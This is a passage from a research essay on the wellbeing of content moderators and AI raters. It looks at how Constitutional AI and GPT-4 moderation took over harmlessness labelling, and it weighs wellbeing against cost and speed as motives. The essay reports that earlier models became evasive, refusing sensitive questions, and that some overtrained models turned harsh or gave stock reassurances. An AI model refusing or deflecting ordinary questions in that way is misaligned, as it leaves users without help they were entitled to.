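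Gauthier and colleagues, however, found no clear link between illness and daily hours spent on distressing content. Most of their moderators did about four hours or less, perhaps because employers set limits, so there was little variation with which to detect an effect. They think a stronger link might appear at longer hours. Their result is therefore weak evidence about someone who reads such material for a whole shift.

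### Content or conditions

Another explanation is that much of the harm comes from the way companies run the job. Some of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had answered advertisements that mentioned customer service or translation, and learned what the work was only when training began. Many had moved to another country for the job, and their work permits had then expired. One said his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Another attributed a colleague's suicide to her being unable to go home to Nigeria. Managers also tracked how busy people were, so one moderator who had finished his videos kept refreshing an empty queue to look active.

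Secrecy made this harder to bear, because confidentiality agreements stopped moderators from talking about their work and some feared that friends would judge them for watching such things. This fits a finding by Gauthier and colleagues that, in their international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about the job had more severe PTSD and depression. In both of their samples, people who thought their employer cared less about wellness were also more depressed. But depression can make people withdraw from friends and take a darker view of their employer, so causation may run in the other direction.

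The comparison group near Seattle also supports the rival explanation. These data labellers and support workers did not expect to see distressing material, yet 31% had probable depression by questionnaire. Hazardous drinking was more common among them (38.5%) than among the moderators (10.5%). Ordinary labelling and support work may therefore cause such problems too.

Working conditions might also explain why the African moderators were so much more distressed than those at Spence and DeMarco's company, but the African moderators saw disturbing material far more often. Two-thirds saw it several times a day, while 29% of the company's moderators saw it daily. In the African survey, moderators at the top of the frequency scale scored about 5.4 points higher on distress than those at the bottom, and the average scores of the two groups of moderators differ by 11.2 points. Exposure frequency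 could therefore account for roughly half of the gap at most. The rest may be due to worse conditions, or to worse material and a more self-selected sample.

Content still seems to matter when working conditions are similar. The American moderators had about the same pay and hours as the comparison group, and a similar share worked directly for a large technology company. Yet they had more current mood disorders, and their worst work-related memories distressed them more. Workplace culture predicted depression but not PTSD. AI feedback would therefore probably do more to prevent intrusive memories than to prevent the low mood that comes with a bad job.

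### Protection without automation

Employers can reduce the harm while people continue to do the work, most simply by letting them refuse tasks. DeepMind's raters could skip any task or rule without penalty, and two skipped conversations about sex because they felt uncomfortable. But in the reading task they had to see a conversation before they could decline it. One rater said even being asked to consider a task could be upsetting.

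The evidence on dose suggests that time limits and rotation could help. If the pattern at the company in Spence and DeMarco's study reflects cause and effect, moving someone from daily to weekly exposure would bring most of the benefit of removing the material. But rotation also exposes more people to it. Testing whether limits help would require assigning some moderators to a limit and others to none, which neither this study nor the one by Gauthier and colleagues did.

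Researchers have done more to test blurring and greyscale, which make images less vivid. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such filters reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. However, *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2022) notes that blurred images can be hard to make out and can strain the eyes. An African moderator said that a tool that greyed out parts of images made her miss violations, which lowered her accuracy score. Filters are also of little use to most chatbot raters, who have to read a passage to judge it.

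Evidence for counselling is mixed. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used the counselling service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering, but their general distress was no lower. Counselling could still have reduced distress if the most distressed moderators were the most likely to seek help. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. In Africa, all 15 moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their employers' programmes unhelpful and believed that counsellors passed what they heard to managers. One calculated that the two therapists on her shift could see at most 42 of more than 200 people a day.

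Results for moderators trained in how to cope are more encouraging. Savio and colleagues, who work for the outsourcing firm TaskUs, followed 311 of its moderators through a resilience programme held during paid hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 about a year later. Burnout rose slightly. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the scores might have stayed level without the programme. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk. Only 131 people answered the last survey, and they had started out a little less stressed than the group as a whole.

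If measures like these worked well, the wellbeing argument for AI feedback would be much weaker. The total harm depends roughly on how much disturbing material people read and how badly each piece affects them. AI feedback reduces the amount they read, but it would prevent less harm if good protection had already reduced the effect of each piece. A developer that could protect its raters' wellbeing would need other reasons to replace them, such as cost, speed or accuracy.

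The evidence does not yet support that much confidence in protective measures. They also work only while an employer pays for them and lets people use them, whereas a passage that no one reads cannot hurt a rater under any employer. The argument for sparing raters exposure is strongest for the most extreme material and for firms that treat their workers badly, and it is weak for the mild conversations that most of DeepMind's raters had.

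Automation can also take away the income that Sama's labellers had wanted to keep, which may affect their wellbeing too. In the African survey, former moderators with no other job scored about four points higher for distress than those who had found one. Unemployment may have increased their distress, or illness may have kept them from finding work. Even so, some moderators wanted machines to take over part of the job. Jelani, who used to moderate for Meta, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that there were cases no human should handle. Mahdi, a former TikTok moderator, doubted that companies could rely completely on AI, and wanted them to put the most dangerous material in a separate queue for a few people with longer breaks.

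## What Constitutional AI took over from raters and what it left them

On 15 December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model takes over the raters' job of labelling responses for harmlessness, using a short list of written principles called the constitution. They also wanted a model that would explain its refusals instead of dodging sensitive questions. The training still drew on a great deal of human work, some of which had exposed people to harmful text, although the abstract describes the constitution as the only human oversight.

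### Revising harmful answers

Training starts with a model that Anthropic had already trained through RLHF using only helpfulness labels, so it goes along with many harmful requests. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the model is asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it advises going when the store is busy and taking small things such as candy and gum.

The software then added an instruction to identify anything harmful in the answer. The model wrote that it had given practical advice on committing a crime. The software added another instruction, to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advised against stealing and mentioned food banks and assistance programmes for people struggling to afford groceries.

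Each principle pairs a request for criticism with a matching request for revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and the software picked one at random for each round. Some cover harm in general, while others cover sexism, help with crime or suitability for young children. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put a few worked examples before each request.

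Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision. In the grocery example, the first revision had already removed the harmful advice, as first revisions typically did. The model's second critique described the new answer as perfect, its third recommended condemning theft more strongly, and its fourth suggested that talk of the law might be too intense for children. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

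The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, training it further so that it would give similar answers straight away. They also included ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. When asked about the grocery store, the fine-tuned model should decline and suggest a food bank without being prompted to criticise itself.

Constitutional AI did not require anyone to read the shoplifting advice. In Anthropic's earlier method, a crowdworker would have elicited such an answer, read it beside another and chosen the worse one. The new method may well produce a larger amount of harmful text, because the helpful-only model first answers all 182,831 red-team prompts and tends to comply with them. People read very little of that text, although the researchers did inspect samples.

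### Choosing the less harmful answer

The fine-tuned model next writes two answers to each red-team prompt. Suppose answer A to the grocery prompt declines politely and mentions a food bank, while answer B declines and calls the user a disgrace. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle for choosing between them, then completes the phrase "The answer is". The researchers wrote 16 principles for this step too. Under one, the feedback model should choose the answer that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give, and under another it should avoid answers that are too preachy.

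A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The researchers took the feedback model's probabilities for A and B and rescaled them to add up to one:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.15, then the harmlessness label, p, is 0.8. A human rater's choice would have counted as 1 or 0. Training moves the preference model's own estimate, σ(r(A) − r(B)), towards p, so a label of 0.8 moves the gap between the two scores towards ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Keeping the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 1 or 0, probably because they matched fairly well how often the feedback model was right.

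The researchers also tried having the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. After arguing for one answer, the model gave it a probability close to 1, even when the two were nearly equally good. The researchers kept these labels between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the difference in score that a label can imply between two answers to about 0.4. Without this limit, the finished model gave more extreme answers.

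The preference model also learned from 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Without those comparisons, it might have rewarded an assistant for refusing everything. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of training methods, notes that the final stage, reinforcement learning, is the same as in Anthropic's earlier RLHF. The fine-tuned model answers the grocery prompt again and learns from the preference model's score, so no person has to read the answer.

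### What crowdworkers thought of the models

Crowdworkers tested the finished models for helpfulness and, in separate tests, for harmlessness. They chatted with two models at a time and chose between their replies at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores. A model that scores D points higher than another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them.

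At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human feedback. The version with written reasoning was slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than the version without it. After fine-tuning on its revisions alone, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the one trained on people's harmlessness labels. It became less harmful than both only after reinforcement learning with the feedback model's comparisons, the part of the method that directly replaces raters.

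The test did not cleanly compare human and machine judgement, however, because the two sets of labels rewarded different things. For the human labels, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmful answer. A model that says "I can't answer that" does well by this standard, and the model trained on these labels became evasive. For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on the old labels therefore lost points for behaviour that its training had rewarded. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have produced a better model.

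The AI-feedback models had other advantages. They had learned from their revisions before reinforcement learning began, while the human-feedback models started from a model that had only learned to predict text. They also had far more harmlessness comparisons to learn from. The result is good evidence that a developer can train a less harmful model without new harmlessness labels from people, but weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than a person with the same instructions.

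Some overtrained models became harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or answered most red-team prompts with stock phrases assuring users that they were valued. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that Constitutional AI makes models somewhat less helpful, and that a small model, Llama 3-8B, suffered model collapse, which is damage caused by training on machine-written text. But the Swiss AI Initiative has used principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values to train its model, Apertus.

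### How many labels AI feedback spared

The feedback model made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each red-team prompt. Human raters had made about 44,000 for Bai and colleagues' April 2022 paper on RLHF, less than a quarter as many, so the model's total is not the number that people would otherwise have made. About 42,000 of the human comparisons came from conversations with the team's first model, and another 2,000 from conversations with an improved one. The last phase of data collection, which lasted about five weeks, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none for harmlessness.

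There are so many more AI-labeled comparisons mostly because a model also wrote most of the prompts. When people don't have to write the prompts or label the comparisons, a developer can add as many examples as its computers can handle. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay people for 182,831 comparisons when a model trained on 44,000 already worked reasonably well.

Even 44,000 is too high a count of the labels that the December experiment spared people from producing, because those labels already existed. Anthropic used them to train the human-feedback model that it compared with the new models. AI feedback saves people from reading harmful text only when a developer would otherwise have collected new labels.

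Anthropic did have reason to want a new set of labels, since the old ones had taught its model to be evasive. To correct this with human feedback, it would have had to give crowdworkers new instructions and ask them to compare thousands of answers again. With Constitutional AI, it could rewrite a few principles and have the feedback model repeat the comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same point about any change of policy, since RLHF requires crowdworkers to learn the new rules and label many more outputs. If each new set were as large as the old one, AI feedback would spare people about 44,000 comparisons per policy change.

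The 44,000 comparisons come from roughly 11,000 conversations, at about four comparisons per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues found that crowdworkers could complete at least ten red-teaming conversations an hour, so the whole set would take them up to 1,100 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work for six people.

A feedback model would not save all of those hours, though, because the same crowdworker wrote the attack and chose the more harmful reply. If people still wrote the attacks, they would have to read the model's replies to decide what to write next, but they would read one reply per turn instead of two. AI feedback can spare people the whole conversation only if a model also writes the attacks.

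### The work that stayed with people

Constitutional AI had very different effects on the four tasks that expose raters:

| Task | Done by people | Done by models | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers for harmlessness during training | None | 182,831 comparisons | Removed |
| Red teaming to collect prompts | 42,496 prompts, all from earlier projects | 631,477 prompts | Reduced |
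| Testing trained models | 8,135 harmlessness comparisons | Scores for answers to 64 prompts | Mostly left alone |
| Labelling passages for a content classifier | Outside the method | Outside the method | Left alone |

People wrote 23% of the red-team prompts used for the harmlessness comparisons. The researchers generated the other 140,335 by showing a model a few examples and having it write more. They used the same technique to add 491,142 prompts for reinforcement learning, which lowered the human share to about 6%. A developer can therefore expand a small set of human-written attacks many times over without hiring more red teamers.

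Anthropic took its human-written prompts from red-teaming projects it had already run. There were 42,496 of them, very close to the 42,000 comparisons in the main human-labelled set. At each turn, a crowdworker's message was a prompt and the choice that followed was a comparison, so the two sets may consist largely of the same turns. If so, for most of the human-written prompts that the feedback model labelled, a crowdworker had already read a pair of answers and picked the worse one. The December project added little to the crowdworkers' exposure because it reused what they had produced.

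The burden on red teamers seems to have been modest on average, although the work was unevenly shared. The 50 or so people who produced most of the attacks wrote more than 600 each, which would have taken up to about 60 hours. Red teamers could choose topics they were comfortable with. In a sample of the conversations, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and dishonest behaviour such as cheating, while child abuse and self-harm were less common. Ganguli and colleagues report that red teamers enjoyed the task.

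The reviewers who reread the conversations rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 4. Their average ratings were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for afraid and 1.73 for attentive. These averages come from 49 responses by 15 people. The survey was optional, so reviewers who disliked the work may have been less likely to answer. Even so, the exposure was probably much less harmful than the Nairobi labellers' work. A developer that needed attacks about child abuse would be asking far more of the people who wrote them.

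Ganguli and colleagues released the attacks to the public, so other developers can reuse them and avoid some of this work. The release also creates a smaller risk, which the team acknowledges, because anyone who reads the dataset may come across upsetting material.

Testing the models still required new exposure to harmful content. Crowdworkers made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 versions of the models, nearly a fifth of the number in the old training set. They also wrote the human side of every conversation, so they were red teaming as well as testing. Some of the models were trained only to be helpful, and those became more willing to assist with dangerous requests as training went on. The amount of testing depends on how many versions a developer wants to compare, so automating the training labels doesn't reduce it. If developers train more versions because labels are easier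 to get, testing may even increase.

A scoring model did some of the grading. For each model version tested this way, the researchers generated 256 answers to each of 64 red-team prompts, and the scoring model rated how harmful they were. That made 16,384 answers per version, far more than Anthropic could reasonably have asked crowdworkers to read. But the scoring model had learned from the success ratings that red teamers gave their own conversations in an earlier project, so people had already done the disturbing work, as they had for the prompts.

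Constitutional AI does not involve a content classifier, so it would not have replaced the work Sama did for OpenAI. Bai and colleagues did test language models on similar work, having them decide whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in 254 conversations and sort 287 examples into nine types of harm. The results suggested that this work would become easier to automate as models improved. But the correct answers for both tests came from crowdworkers who had read the conversations.

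People also made the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which far outnumbered the human harmlessness labels that the method did without. Most of these comparisons involved ordinary requests for advice or help with writing, so they added little to raters' exposure to harmful content. The method still needed a large human workforce to make them. Constitutional AI did without annotators only for the harmlessness comparisons used in training, although *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) states that it has none.

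Crowdworkers still do several of these jobs for Anthropic. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work obtained through outside platforms, but does not give the number of judgements people made. *Anthropic's Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions both preference data and machine-written data, but does not separate human preference labels from machine ones. The 2022 paper, unlike these documents, gives enough detail to count who did what.

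## When companies gave rater wellbeing as a reason, and how it compares with cost

Anthropic ended one kind of exposure when it had a model compare answers for harmlessness, but it may not have done so for the raters' sake. Suppose a developer replaces its raters because a model is cheaper, then later notices that nobody has to read the worst answers any more and says so in an announcement. Sparing the raters is then a real benefit and a publicly stated reason, but it did not cause the decision. It would be a cause only if the developer would have decided differently without it, for instance by keeping its raters if the text had been pleasant to read.

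Published documents are good evidence of which reasons a company stated and when. They are much weaker evidence of why it adopted AI feedback, since a company can leave out a reason that mattered or add one that did not.

### Four motives and an afterthought

Bai and colleagues did not mention raters' wellbeing when they listed four motives for Constitutional AI in December 2022, or when they called resistance to red-team attacks another major motivation later in the paper. The four motives were to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, to train an assistant that did not dodge sensitive questions, to make the principles behind its behaviour easier to inspect, and to experiment faster by not collecting new human labels each time the goal changed.

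Bai and colleagues mention sparing people this work only in the last sentence of their section on broader impacts. They first warn that developers who need less human feedback might release models that people have not observed closely enough, then add the benefit that "we may no longer need an army of human red teamers" to do such "unsavory work". This reads like a benefit the team noticed after explaining and testing the method, and mentioned to offset a drawback.

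The remark is also about red teamers, not the raters who compare answers. The team said that automation might later spare red teamers exposure to harmful content, though it had only partly automated their work. It did not mention that it had already spared raters this exposure by having a model compare the answers.

Bai and colleagues did not list sparing raters from harmful content as a motive, but that is weak evidence that nobody at Anthropic cared about exposure. They did not list saving money either, although they wrote that AI supervision might be more efficient than collecting human feedback, and a start-up presumably cared what its labels cost. Researchers writing for other researchers tend to give scientific reasons, and can leave out both the budget and the welfare of the people they hire.

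### How the reason moved up in 2023

In April 2023 Anthropic summarised the work of Bai and colleagues in a short policy memo. The memo gave three reasons why the method mattered: the models were less harmful with little loss of helpfulness, their principles were easier to inspect, and the method could be scaled up without tens of thousands of human labels. Under the third, Anthropic wrote in a single sentence that the method was more efficient and did not require exposing crowdworkers to "potentially offensive model outputs".

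This described the method more accurately than the remark about red teamers, because the model had taken over the job of comparing answers. It still gave the method slightly too much credit, since crowdworkers had compared answers when they tested the finished models.

The memo also lists seven policy highlights, none of which mentions exposure. In one of them, Anthropic wrote that other developers have an incentive to adopt Constitutional AI because it improves performance and lowers the cost of alignment.

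A month later, Anthropic published a post about the constitution behind its chatbot, Claude, which listed disturbing outputs first among the faults of human feedback. Press coverage emphasized different parts of the argument. Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* began with the people who had to look at "really horrific and disturbing outputs" before turning to the shortage of time and resources. Its writer added that nobody should be paid $1.50 an hour by Meta to see such things. The Decoder highlighted independence from human contractors and the ability to change the rules as needed.

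OpenAI gave the same reason in August 2023. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*, its post about having GPT-4 label content according to a written policy, lists three benefits. Labels would be more consistent, because people interpret detailed policies differently and take time to absorb changes. Revising a policy would take hours instead of months. The last benefit is "reduced mental burden". OpenAI says that constant exposure to harmful content can exhaust moderators emotionally and that automating the work is good for their wellbeing.

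The order makes the reason look less prominent than it was, because OpenAI also raised the mental burden in its opening paragraph and when it described the problems with human moderation. It did not mention wages. The system was closer than Constitutional AI to the job that Sama's workers had done, because GPT-4 sorted content under a policy and a developer could use its labels to train a smaller model. But OpenAI wrote only about moderators on digital platforms, not about the people who had labelled text for its own filter.

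### What happened to the reason after 2023

Researchers mostly went on writing about money and speed. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google noted that good human preference labels are expensive, and tested AI feedback on summaries, helpful answers and harmless answers. They estimated that machine labels were more than ten times cheaper and said they were quicker to collect. People who judged the finished models rated 88% of answers from the AI-feedback model as harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. A developer could adopt AI feedback because of that result without considering what raters had to read.

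Later overviews describe the problem in similar terms. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for tasks where human labels are "scarce, costly, or inconsistent". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, says the lower price let people experiment who previously could not afford to. A statistical review with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), calls the cost of large-scale human annotation a main limitation of the older approach and presents AI feedback as the solution.

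In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a much longer constitution. In the post announcing it, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human raters rank responses in RLHF, but the post does not mention raters or what they might be spared, though it does discuss Claude's wellbeing.

By 2026, the debate had moved on to what kind of constitution trains a model best. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) defend explaining values to the model over giving it unexplained rules. They write that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Developers no longer had to justify using a model to rank answers,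 so they had less reason to mention the people who used to do it.

Social media is a harder case for the wellbeing reason because companies there were still replacing people. In a March announcement, Meta (2026) described AI systems that would take over more content enforcement while the company relied less on outside vendors. It listed "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the jobs better suited to technology, but did not say that those reviews hurt the people doing them, and did not mention cost. Meta argued that the systems were more accurate and worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages.

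Meta also said it would deploy the systems only once they consistently performed better than its current methods. This condition is more informative than its list of benefits. If reviewers' health had counted as a reason in itself, a system that just matched people on graphic content would have been good enough to deploy, because it would have spared them from viewing it.

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was handling half of Meta's content review tasks in June and that the company wanted it to handle 90% by the end of the year. The target is a share of tasks, not of staff as the headline suggests. Employees later complained of depleted teams and of systems that misjudged nuance, particularly outside English. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta answered that the systems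 made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

The wellbeing argument came from an outsider, the writer Charles Arthur, rather than from Meta. Heer (2026) quotes him in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* as saying that people disapprove when moderators are traumatised, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does the work without traumatising anyone. Heer agreed that Meta would be criticised either way, but blamed the company for building platforms too big to manage.

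Meta may have had a legal reason not to discuss its reviewers' health. It is defending a suit in Kenya over moderators' trauma, and a public statement that graphic content harms reviewers could help the plaintiffs. If so, the wellbeing reason can be most awkward for a company to give where the harm is best documented.

### What the dates can show

TIME published its report on the Nairobi labellers five weeks after the Constitutional AI paper came out, so the report cannot have prompted the method or the remark about unsavoury work. But TIME had already made the harm to moderators public in its investigation of Sama's Facebook work, ten months before the paper, so Anthropic's researchers could easily have known about it.

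The later documents fit the idea that TIME's report changed the emphasis. Anthropic mentioned crowdworkers' exposure within three months of the report and moved disturbing outputs to the top of its list within four. OpenAI's post came seven months after the report and about a month after the former Sama workers petitioned Kenya's parliament.

But the audience also changed over those months. Anthropic wrote the December paper for researchers, the April memo for people in policy and the May post for the general public. Most readers understand at once why nobody should have to read descriptions of abuse all day, but few have an opinion about preference models, so Anthropic might have put disturbing outputs first in a public post even if TIME had never run the story. The Google paper supports this explanation because it appeared after TIME's report and still based its case on cost and speed,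 although the comparison is a rough one because Google is a different company.

### Sincere or reputational

There is some evidence that Anthropic's concern was sincere. Before the TIME report, Ganguli and colleagues had taken precautions to protect the crowdworkers in Anthropic's red-teaming project. Ganguli also co-wrote the Constitutional AI paper. The precautions took effort, and the company had no scandal of its own to answer at the time, so it did not invent the concern for its 2023 documents.

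OpenAI had more to gain from looking considerate, since it was the client in TIME's story. The August post was also partly a sales pitch, telling readers that anyone with access to its models could set up the same system. The third benefit would have appealed to a platform worried about lawsuits from its moderators. But when OpenAI replied to the petition in Kenya, it did not suggest that a model could take over the labelling. If the company had mainly been looking for a defence, it would probably have used that argument, its best one, in the reply.

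Neither company published evidence that would help settle the matter, such as how many hours of reading it expected to save or a record that it discussed raters' exposure when it chose the method. People in the same company can also have different motives. A researcher may have wanted to stop sending abuse to crowdworkers, while a colleague in communications thought this reason would sound good in a post.

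A company that automates a job because it fears bad press has still let raters' exposure to harmful content change its decision, even if it doesn't sincerely care about the raters. Sama dropped its work for OpenAI during a publicity crisis, and its workers stopped reading the harmful passages regardless of how its executives felt about them. But a reputational motive depends on outsiders finding out about the exposure, so it gives a developer little reason to protect raters whom journalists haven't met.

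Anthropic's four stated reasons for trying Constitutional AI would have been enough without any concern for raters. All four would still have applied if the answers had been harmless to read but human labels had still taught the model to be evasive and taken weeks to replace. Concern for raters may have made the decision easier, but there is no sign in the documents that the decision depended on it.

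### The price of 182,831 labels

The money at stake is easier to estimate, at least roughly. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the Nairobi work, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. That works out to $0.45 a passage at the 250 passages a shift some workers recalled, and $1.61 at the 70 that Sama reported.

The table gives the cost of the 182,831 comparisons made by the feedback model. People would probably never have made that many, so it also gives the cost of the 44,000 in Anthropic's earlier human-made set. These figures can be checked against Lee and colleagues' estimates of $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a machine label.

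| Basis for the price | Per label | 44,000 labels | 182,831 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama's rate, 250 passages a shift | $0.45 | $20,000 | $82,000 |
| Google's estimate for a human label | $0.67 | $29,000 | $122,000 |
| Sama's rate, 70 passages a shift | $1.61 | $71,000 | $294,000 |
| Google's estimate for a machine label | $0.06 | $2,600 | $11,000 |

The tasks differ, so these figures give only an order of magnitude. Sama's workers sorted single passages, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two replies. Anthropic's red teamers lived in the United States, where an hour of work usually costs far more than in Nairobi. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that data labellers earn $1.77 per task on average. At that rate, the larger set would cost about $324,000 before any middleman took a share, but the average covers all kinds of labelling.

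Even the highest of these totals is small for a company that trains large language models. OpenAI's entire business with Sama had a nominal value of only about $200,000. But a university group or small start-up might be unable to run an experiment if one set of labels cost $20,000 to $71,000. The 2025 book describes such groups as previously priced out.

### Whether wages or speed saved more

Human labels also take time. Thirty-six raters, about as many as Sama assigned to OpenAI's text, would need 20 working days to make 182,831 comparisons at 250 a shift, or 73 working days at 70 a shift. At either pace, a week of their work would cost $20,250 at Sama's rate. If a week's delay costs the developer more than that, AI feedback saves more money through speed than by replacing the raters' labor.

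For a large developer it very probably does. Four engineers at $300,000 a year each, a made-up but plausible figure, cost about $23,000 a week. They would find other work while they waited, so the delay would not waste all of that, but a late model also delays revenue and gives competitors a lead. The developer could shorten the wait by hiring more raters for the same total wages, though it would have to find them, teach them the rules and check their work.

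The gap widens when a developer keeps changing which traits it wants labeled. Bai and colleagues expected that AI feedback would let researchers generate labels for dozens of traits and study how they interact. If each trait needed 44,000 comparisons, three dozen raters would take between five months and more than a year and a half to label two dozen traits. Few teams would hire people for such a project, so AI feedback makes new experiments practical here rather than saving wages.

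The documents fit this ranking. Bai and colleagues listed shorter experiments as a motive but not wages, and OpenAI advertised a cycle of hours instead of months without giving a price. Companies may prefer not to boast about saving money on people who earn less than $2 an hour, so their silence about wages is weak evidence, but the arithmetic also supports the ranking.

Exposure to harmful content barely affected the price of labeling. Sama paid its agents about $70 a month extra because the material was explicit, which was about 3% of the roughly $2,400 OpenAI paid for a month of one worker's time. A developer considering only cost would therefore have had almost no more reason to automate the labeling of descriptions of abuse than the labeling of dull text.

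A developer that insisted on humane conditions for its raters would have had a stronger financial reason to replace them. Slowing a rater from 250 passages a shift to 70 cuts the day's exposure by almost three-quarters, but makes each label more than three times as expensive. Over 182,831 labels, the slower pace would add about $212,000.

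## Which safety judgements were automated first

The order in which developers handed safety judgements to models is some evidence of why they did it, because a company can disguise its reasons more easily than its choice of what to automate. A developer that mainly wanted to protect its raters would presumably start with the material that hurts them most, while one that wanted to cut its labelling bill would start wherever it bought the most labels.

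### What each motive predicts

If developers wanted to spare raters, they should have automated the most disturbing categories, such as descriptions of child abuse, before insults. They should also have automated images before text, assuming they thought images were more disturbing.

A developer trying to save money would have automated helpfulness judgements first, because they made up the larger set. Anthropic had 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and about 44,000 for harmlessness. At Google's estimate of $0.67 a label, the helpfulness comparisons would cost about $91,000 and the harmlessness comparisons about $29,000.

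Judgements that a written rule can capture are technically easier to automate. It is much easier to write a rule for whether an answer contains an apology than for whether a joke is cruel. Speed is a stronger reason to automate judgements whose rules change often, because each change makes some of the old human labels wrong. The law probably matters most for material that is illegal to possess, since a developer cannot lawfully send it to raters.

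These predictions overlap. A graphic description of a murder is both disturbing and easy to recognise, so a developer might automate that category early for either reason. Cases where two motives would have led to different choices are the most useful for telling them apart.

### The moderation classifier

OpenAI's content classifier, published in August 2022, judges each passage separately on five main categories and three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI automated all eight judgements together, with no sign that it began with the most severe content. The labels came from raters it hired through outside vendors.

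Building the classifier meant showing raters a higher proportion of harmful text. When Markov and colleagues used an early classifier to help choose passages, about 40% were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% when they picked passages at random. In a batch of 2,000, raters would therefore see about 800 harmful passages instead of 68. The number containing sexual text about minors would rise from about 5 to 48.

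The method removed most of the harmless passages, so raters had fewer breaks from the harmful ones. They did not necessarily read more harmful text in total, because a classifier needs a certain number of harmful examples either way, and finding them at random would have taken far more reading. Checking the labels added to the reading. The team audited passages that its model flagged as possibly mislabelled, and if more than 30% of those audited were wrong, people relabelled the whole suspect group.

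Markov and colleagues considered the raters' welfare. They wrote that counsellors vetted raters before they opted in, and that raters knew the risks and could leave at any point. In their acknowledgements, they thanked these workers for helping to build systems that would make moderation "less demanding of human labor". That benefit would go to future moderators, and the raters had to read the harmful text to make it possible. The classifier's main purpose was to detect harmful text reliably in OpenAI's real traffic, which is far too much for people to read.

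### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Constitutional AI is the best evidence that concern for raters' wellbeing motivated AI feedback. It first gave a model the judgements that involved reading abuse, and left the much larger set of mostly ordinary helpfulness comparisons to human raters. If the main aim had been to cut costs, the helpfulness comparisons would have been automated first.

Bai and colleagues gave a different explanation. Their earlier assistant could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message, because human raters had rewarded evasiveness when judging harmlessness.

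This explains which labels Anthropic wanted to replace, but not why it replaced them with a model's, since new instructions to crowdworkers might also have solved the problem. Bai and colleagues gave part of the reason in a footnote. They wrote that they could have mixed human and machine labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness, but left out the human harmlessness labels because their goal was to demonstrate the technique. If they had kept those labels, nobody could have told whether the machine labels were good enough by themselves. Using only machine labels for harmlessness was therefore partly an experimental design choice, and a company training a product might reasonably have used both kinds.

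The footnote does not settle why they chose harmlessness for the demonstration. They may have chosen it partly because harm is easier for a model to judge. A model has to know some tax law to judge which of two answers about it is more helpful, but it can recognise advice on shoplifting without special knowledge. Before trying the method, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better answer in 438 comparisons. Models already chose correctly well over 90% of the time on the 221 older comparisons, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle kinds of harm. The results encouraged them to go ahead, but do not establish that harm was easier to judge, because the older comparisons also covered helpfulness and honesty.

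Anthropic used the feedback model to compare answers to every kind of red-team prompt at once, including prompts about stealing from a grocery store, rather than starting with the worst material. Concern for raters is consistent with automating harmlessness judgements before helpfulness ones, but the human labels favoured evasive answers, which would have been a reason to do so even if the labelling had been pleasant.

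### GPT-4 as a judge of refusals and sexual text

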